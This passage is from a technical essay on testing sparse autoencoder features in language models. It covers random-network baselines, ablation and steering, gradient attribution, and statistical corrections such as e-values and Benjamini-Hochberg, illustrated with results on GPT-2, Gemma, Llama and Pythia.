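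For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description, then used it to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that the input already consists of sparse features. If $x = Dz$, with $z$ sparse, then a random layer produces $Wx = (WD)z$. The layer changes the directions, but the same sparse $z$ generates the output, and an SAE may recover it.

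They also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3. Entropy increased with depth in the trained models, but stayed low in the random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that the description scores miss how abstract a feature is, and do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from training.

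Several replies in a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, attribute a random network's good scores to the scoring method, because the network is full of features that fire on one token, and these are the easiest to describe. One reply quotes a 2023 experiment by Anthropic on a one-layer model with random weights. Its SAE found many single-token features, but the researchers could not make much sense of the others. The entropy measurements support this criticism, but a sweep can have the same problem as the description scores, since single-token features may rank near the top if a concept has a few telltale words.

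A similar dispute arose over saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a classifier. A 2018 study reported that random networks produced maps much like those of trained ones. *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) attributed the similarity to the comparison, which ignored the signs of the values and counted pixels whose values were zero by construction. Once the comparison accounted for both, the maps that one widely used method produced for trained and random networks were uncorrelated. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* warns against using such tests as the main criterion for choosing an explanation method.

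Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's output direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These SAEs were almost as good as ordinary ones at representing concepts with a few features, scoring 0.69 compared with 0.72. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features, and with so many partly random directions, some will probably align with almost any concept the activations encode. A high score at the top of a sweep is therefore weak evidence that SAE training isolated the concept.

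### Using the baseline in a sweep

A feature in a trained model's SAE has no counterpart in a random network's SAE, so the researcher has to compare whole sweeps, for example by their highest score or the number of features that pass. Even if features had counterparts, testing each one against random networks would be impractical. Listing 50 of 10,000 features with Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% requires p-values of 0.0005 or less for those 50, and p-values that small require at least 1,999 random networks, each with its own SAE.

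Some nulls take less work but answer narrower questions. For a sweep of neurons, the researcher can rotate a layer's activations at random, which keeps all the information but mixes the neurons together. If the mixtures score as well as the neurons, individual neurons have no special relation to the concept. To check whether features only recognise particular words, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gives each word a random part of speech and retrains the classifier. A classifier that relied only on word identity would learn the random labels just as well as the real ones.

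If the random network does as well as the trained one, the sweep gives no evidence that the model learned the concept, although the features may still be useful for finding texts that contain it. If the trained network does better, training may only have improved its representation of the confounder. For example, a trained model probably represents multiple-choice formatting far better than a random one, so a feature for that format could easily pass the random-network test but fail when the researcher compares texts in the same format.

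## Whether an associated feature affects the model's output

Matched texts and random networks help show what a feature represents, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. A layer's activations can contain information that later layers don't use, so a feature may track sentiment closely without affecting the model's next words. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment called amnesic probing, in which researchers removed the information that a classifier had found in a model's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. The classifier's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the task depended on that information.

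An SAE feature can be associated with a concept but have little effect on the model's output. Ma and colleagues selected features that fired more on reasoning text. When they steered the model with these features in a small experiment, its benchmark results hardly changed. They conclude that SAEs can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning.

### Ablation, steering and attribution

An ablation test removes a feature's contribution and compares the model's output before and after. Each SAE feature has a direction in the model's activations, given by its column of $W_{dec}$. Zero-ablation subtracts the feature's activation times that direction, while mean-ablation replaces the feature's activation with its average. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction, whether or not the feature fired.

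Gradient attribution estimates the effect of such a change without making it. If $h$ stands for the activations, $\Delta$ for the change and $F$ for the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, then

$$F(h+\Delta) - F(h) \approx \Delta\cdot\nabla F(h).$$

One backward pass on a text gives the gradient $\nabla F$, which can be used to estimate the effect of every feature in the layer. Estimating the effects of 10,000 features on 200 texts therefore takes 200 backward passes, whereas ablating them one at a time takes two million runs. The approximation is good for small changes but can fail for large ones.

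### What activations and labels leave open

Guo and colleagues conclude that a researcher cannot, in general, work out these effects from activations and labels alone, even when the label is the model's own output.

Imagine measuring altitude along a straight road that runs east to west. The measurements show how steeply the ground rises along the road, but they are compatible with any slope to the north. Activations can leave the same kind of gap. Suppose they never vary along some direction $v$ in the data, and let $x_1$ be one observed set of activations. For any number $t$, the function

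$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v\cdot(x-x_1)$$

gives the same output as $F$ on every text, because $v\cdot(x-x_1)$ is always zero there. Every correlation, rank test and classifier weight is therefore the same too. But steering by $\varepsilon v$ changes the output by an extra $\varepsilon t$, which can have any size and either sign.

In every model Guo and colleagues tested, a median of more than 99.9% of the steering change lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This is partly because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, at most eleven at a time. Eleven activations can vary in at most ten directions, while the activation at a single token has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions in these models. Activations from a large and varied collection of texts would vary in more directions.

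Even when the activations vary in every direction, a regression of the output on a feature can give the wrong effect. Guo and colleagues divide its error, relative to the attribution, into three parts and illustrate each with a small example:

- If a feature is always −1 or 1 and the output is its cube, the regression slope is 1, but the gradient at both values is 3.
- If two features always have the same value and the output depends only on the second, the first also has a slope of 1. Steering the first has no effect.
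- If a feature is 0 or 2 equally often and the output is a quarter of its square, the regression predicts that ablation will lower the output by 0.5 on average. The gradient predicts 1.

The second example again shows the problem of redundant features. In the third, the regression happens to be right. Ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 in half the texts, so the average drop is 0.5, and the gradient overstates the effect because the change is large. Attribution can therefore help choose which features to ablate, but it does not replace ablation.

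### Predicting ablations in four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public SAE, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and completing patterns. They chose features on 7,063 prompts using FDFI, a measure of feature importance, then ablated them one at a time on other prompts. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe, which regressed the output on the feature's signal at the last token, predicted it in 17 to 35%.

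The probe does worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time, because it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at the last token, and a prediction of no change counts as an error. Ablation also removes the feature from earlier tokens, so much of the difference in accuracy comes from the probe using only the last token. Pooling over all tokens would reduce this problem.

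The regression coefficient and the attribution can also disagree when steering is applied at the last token, the position the probe uses. Guo and colleagues identified 141 combinations of feature and task in which both measures differed significantly from zero, and the two had opposite signs in 27 of them. When the researchers instead selected the features with the largest coefficients, those coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the actual response to a small steering step. Attribution matched the response almost exactly, which is unsurprising because it is a derivative and the test used a small step on the same prompts. When they steered by five times a feature's maximum activation, the attribution for most FDFI-selected features was off by more than half its own size.

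Guo and colleagues used different scores to pick sets of up to ten features, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the sets chosen by attribution changed the output more than ablating the sets chosen by correlation or a rank test. It also changed the output more than ablating the sets chosen by difference in class means, the usual score in a sweep, in 24 of the 28. The advantage of attribution over FDFI was not statistically clear.

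Attribution had an advantage in this comparison because it selects for the quantity being measured. A feature can also have a large effect on the answer without being related to a particular concept. For example, a feature that keeps the model's output grammatical might affect every answer more than any geography feature does. Identifying the features through which a model uses a concept therefore requires evidence that they are associated with the concept and that they affect the output.

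### Ablating the most enriched features

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* measures how often the two go together. It uses SAEs for two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and defines a feature's concept as the next token that is most overrepresented where the feature fires. From each of the four SAEs, the study took the 150 features with the strongest enrichment, which is the token's frequency where the feature fires divided by its overall frequency. It then ablated them on separate texts and computed

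$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}(\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C})},$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in prediction error where the concept token comes next, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase everywhere else. A feature passed if $S_f$ exceeded 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ was positive. The study also ran the test on control features that fired about as often and as strongly but had other concepts.

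To check the test itself, the study ablated directions that ought to affect the concept token, which it found from the gradient of the model's score for that token. These are the results for the 405 features with enough data and a suitable control:

| Model and layer | Features | Enriched features that passed | Controls that passed | Gradient directions that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
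| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | |

The difference between enriched features and controls is strong evidence for association scores. If none of the 405 features had a concept-specific effect, about 10 would pass by chance, but 183 did. The control rate of 0.5% makes the difference look slightly larger than it is, because each feature had three controls and at least two had to pass. With one control per feature, the rate was 2%, still less than a twentieth of the rate for enriched features, so firing rate and strength alone cannot explain the result.

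On the other hand, more than half of the features with the strongest associations failed. The pass rate was only slightly higher, at 55%, among the top ten in each SAE. The setting also favoured association scores, because the concept was the token the model was about to predict. I expect a lower rate for a concept such as sarcasm, which describes the input and may have little effect on the next word.

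Some features may have failed because the ablation test missed their effects. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of the gradient directions used to check its sensitivity, but these were chosen to have strong effects, and weaker effects would be easier to miss. In the two Pythia-410M layers, ablating the gradient directions often harmed predictions of the concept token less than other predictions, so the check could not show that the test was sensitive there. The test could also miss a feature's effect if a near-duplicate compensated for the ablation. A second test activated features where they were normally inactive. Of the 405 features, 65% passed this test and 70% passed at least one of the two. The activation test had no matched controls, so some of the additional passes may not be specific to the feature.

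The 45% rate also excludes 191 of the original 600 features because their concept token was too rare in the test texts. If they count as failures, the rate falls to 31%. For 118 of the 191, the token was "send", as part of the name "Townsend", and all 140 of its occurrences in the texts used for selection came from one article. Treating those occurrences as independent samples overstated the evidence. The researchers also revised the analysis after seeing a first set of results, but those results were similar, at 46% for enriched features and 7% for controls.

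Finding the same feature in several training runs does not show that it affects the model's output, so an intervention is still needed. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, compared a language model with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. They used crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn features from two models at once. Features specific to one version reappeared in training runs with other random seeds. But in 100 paired ablations, these features showed no task-specific effect beyond that of a random control of the same size. A sample of 100 pairs reliably detects only effects larger than about 0.3 standard deviations of the paired differences, so smaller effects may exist.

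### Features that can steer without firing

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, audited SAEs trained on a small artificial network whose inputs consisted of 32 known features. The network compressed them into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, counted a match as successful if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90, and then tested the matches by ablation and steering.

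In a well-trained SAE, all 22 true features had a successful match, but two of the matching SAE features never fired when the true feature was present. Ablating those two had no effect, even though their directions were almost perfect. The same happened with 3 of 18 successful matches in a deliberately degraded SAE. The figure of up to 77% in the paper's abstract comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched features never fired, but only one of those 17 had reached the 0.90 threshold for a successful match.

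Each of the five silent matches occurred because the network had stored two true features as opposite ends of one axis and the SAE had learned a single feature for that axis. Because SAE activations cannot be negative, this feature fired for one end and stayed silent for the other. When Bal forced its activation below zero, the output for the silent end rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

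Ablation and steering can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same SAE feature. Someone who wants to detect a concept should check that the feature fires and that ablating it has an effect, while someone who wants to change the model's behaviour should test steering directly. A sweep scores activations, so it would exclude Bal's silent matches even though they are useful for steering.

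Bal also tried 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2, with a lower similarity threshold of 0.5 because the concepts' directions had to be estimated from a few prompts. Seven concepts matched a feature, and one of those seven features never fired. This sample is too small to estimate a rate, since one in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to 58%.

### Testing ablation effects with e-values

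Enkhbayar points out that testing many features by ablation creates the same multiple testing problem as scoring them against labels. Researchers may also watch the results come in and stop once they look convincing, which makes ordinary p-values too small. Asiaee (2026) observes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers usually report a single estimate from an intervention experiment, even when they monitored or adapted the evaluation along the way.

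Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* addresses both problems with e-values, which can accumulate evidence one text at a time. A simple version assumes that if a feature has no special effect, its ablation and a control ablation are equally likely to be the one that lowers the right answer's score more. The researcher starts with a value of 1 and, for each new prompt, multiplies it by 1.5 if the feature's ablation lowers the score more and by 0.5 if the control's does. If the feature has no special effect, the expected multiplier is 1, so the expected value stays at 1 whenever the researcher decides to stop adding prompts. If the feature's ablation lowers the score more on 18 of 20 prompts, the value is $1.5^{18}\times0.5^2$, or about 370.

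Khera applies the e-BH rule to the resulting e-values. On GPT-2 small, with a task in which the model must name the person who receives something, the method selected 6 of 89 candidate features at a false discovery rate of 5%. For a list of six, each feature needs an e-value of at least $89/(0.05\times6)$, or about 297. Five of the six had published descriptions that fitted the task. In an artificial problem with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs and found features with larger effects more often.

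Khera also ran knockoffs with normally distributed copies on the same data, and the knockoffs found none of the 89. The two methods test different hypotheses, so this does not show that the ablation test is more powerful. The knockoff null is that a feature adds no information about the label once the other features are known, while Khera's null concerns how removing the feature affects the output. Knockoffs should detect a feature that carries unique information which later layers ignore, but the ablation test should not. If two features are exact duplicates, neither adds information beyond the other, but removing one can still weaken the signal that later layers receive.

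The knockoff list may also have been empty because knockoff+, at a 5% target, selects either no features or at least 20. If Khera used that version and only about six of the candidates were real, the list would have been empty even with perfect copies. The mismatch between normally distributed copies and sparse activations could have reduced power further.

### Shrinking and screening ablation effects

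Ablation effects can go through the same steps as association scores. For each text $i$, the researcher computes the difference $d_{ij}$ by subtracting the model's original output from its output with feature $j$ removed. The estimated effect is the average of these differences over $n$ texts, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. Because each text is compared with itself, differences in difficulty between texts cancel out. The researcher still needs to average the differences for texts from the same template first, or treat those texts as a cluster. The effects and standard errors then go into ashr, or the p-values into Benjamini-Hochberg. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses Benjamini-Hochberg in this way to screen the effects of ablating features that fire on only one vocabulary item.

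The hypothesis of exactly zero effect makes less sense here than for associations. Removing a feature that fires will nearly always change the output slightly, so with enough texts almost every active feature becomes statistically significant. A more informative test requires a minimum effect or compares each ablation with one of the same size in another direction. As with raw differences in activation, the normal approximation is unreliable for features that rarely fire, and ashr's exponent $\alpha$ should probably be near 1.

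The prior should come from features selected in the same way as those being tested. Suppose ablating a feature lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.06 on average over 200 texts, with a standard deviation of 0.40 and therefore a standard error of 0.028. If the candidate features' effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, a prior fitted to them shrinks the estimate to 0.045. A prior fitted to randomly chosen features, whose effects might have a standard deviation of 0.01, would shrink it to 0.007.

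Association scores can improve this prior by serving as an informative covariate for the ablation test. In the running example, where 2% of features have real effects with a standard deviation of 3 standard errors, a z-score of 3 gives an lfdr of 0.73. If 45% of the strongly associated features had real ablation effects with the same standard deviation, a z-score of 3 in the ablation test would give an lfdr of 0.06.

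### Candidates chosen on the same texts

This use of association scores is safe if they come from different texts than the ones used to measure the effect of ablation. Otherwise, a chance pattern in the shared texts can produce both the association and the apparent effect.

Suppose a feature unrelated to the concept fires in 5.5% of all texts, and removing it lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.5 wherever it fires. In a sweep of 200 texts with the concept and 200 without, it happens to fire in 18 of the first group and 4 of the second, which gives its association a z-score of 3.1. If 10,000 null features each fired in 22 of the 400 texts, about 17 of them would fire in at least 18 of the texts with the concept.

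The researcher now ablates the feature on the same texts to see whether its effect is specific to the concept. The average loss is 0.045 in texts with the concept and 0.010 in the others. This difference also has a z-score of 3.1, because every ablation effect is 0.5 times the same yes-or-no record of whether the feature fired. The second test therefore adds no new evidence about the concept, although it seems to confirm the first. On new texts, the expected difference is zero.

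The risk of finding a false effect depends on the hypothesis. If removing a feature makes no average difference at any level of activation, choosing it for its activations does not create a false effect. But the concept-specific test in the example can produce one, and so can any test of features that the researcher chose by their association with the model's output.

The simplest precaution is to ablate on new texts, as both Guo and colleagues and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did for their main ablation results. The correction then only has to cover the candidates. If new texts are unavailable, the researcher can use Bonferroni or Benjamini-Yekutieli by counting every feature in the original sweep and giving those that were not ablated a p-value of 1. For e-BH, the features that were not ablated get an e-value of 0.

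This can require more prompts. A list of six features from 89 candidates requires e-values of 297. If someone had picked the 89 from 10,000 features using the same texts, the e-values would have to be $10{,}000/(0.05\times6)$, or about 33,000. In the betting example, 18 successes in 20 prompts gave an e-value of 370, and reaching 33,000 at the same success rate would take about 35 prompts. Collecting 20 new prompts would usually be easier.
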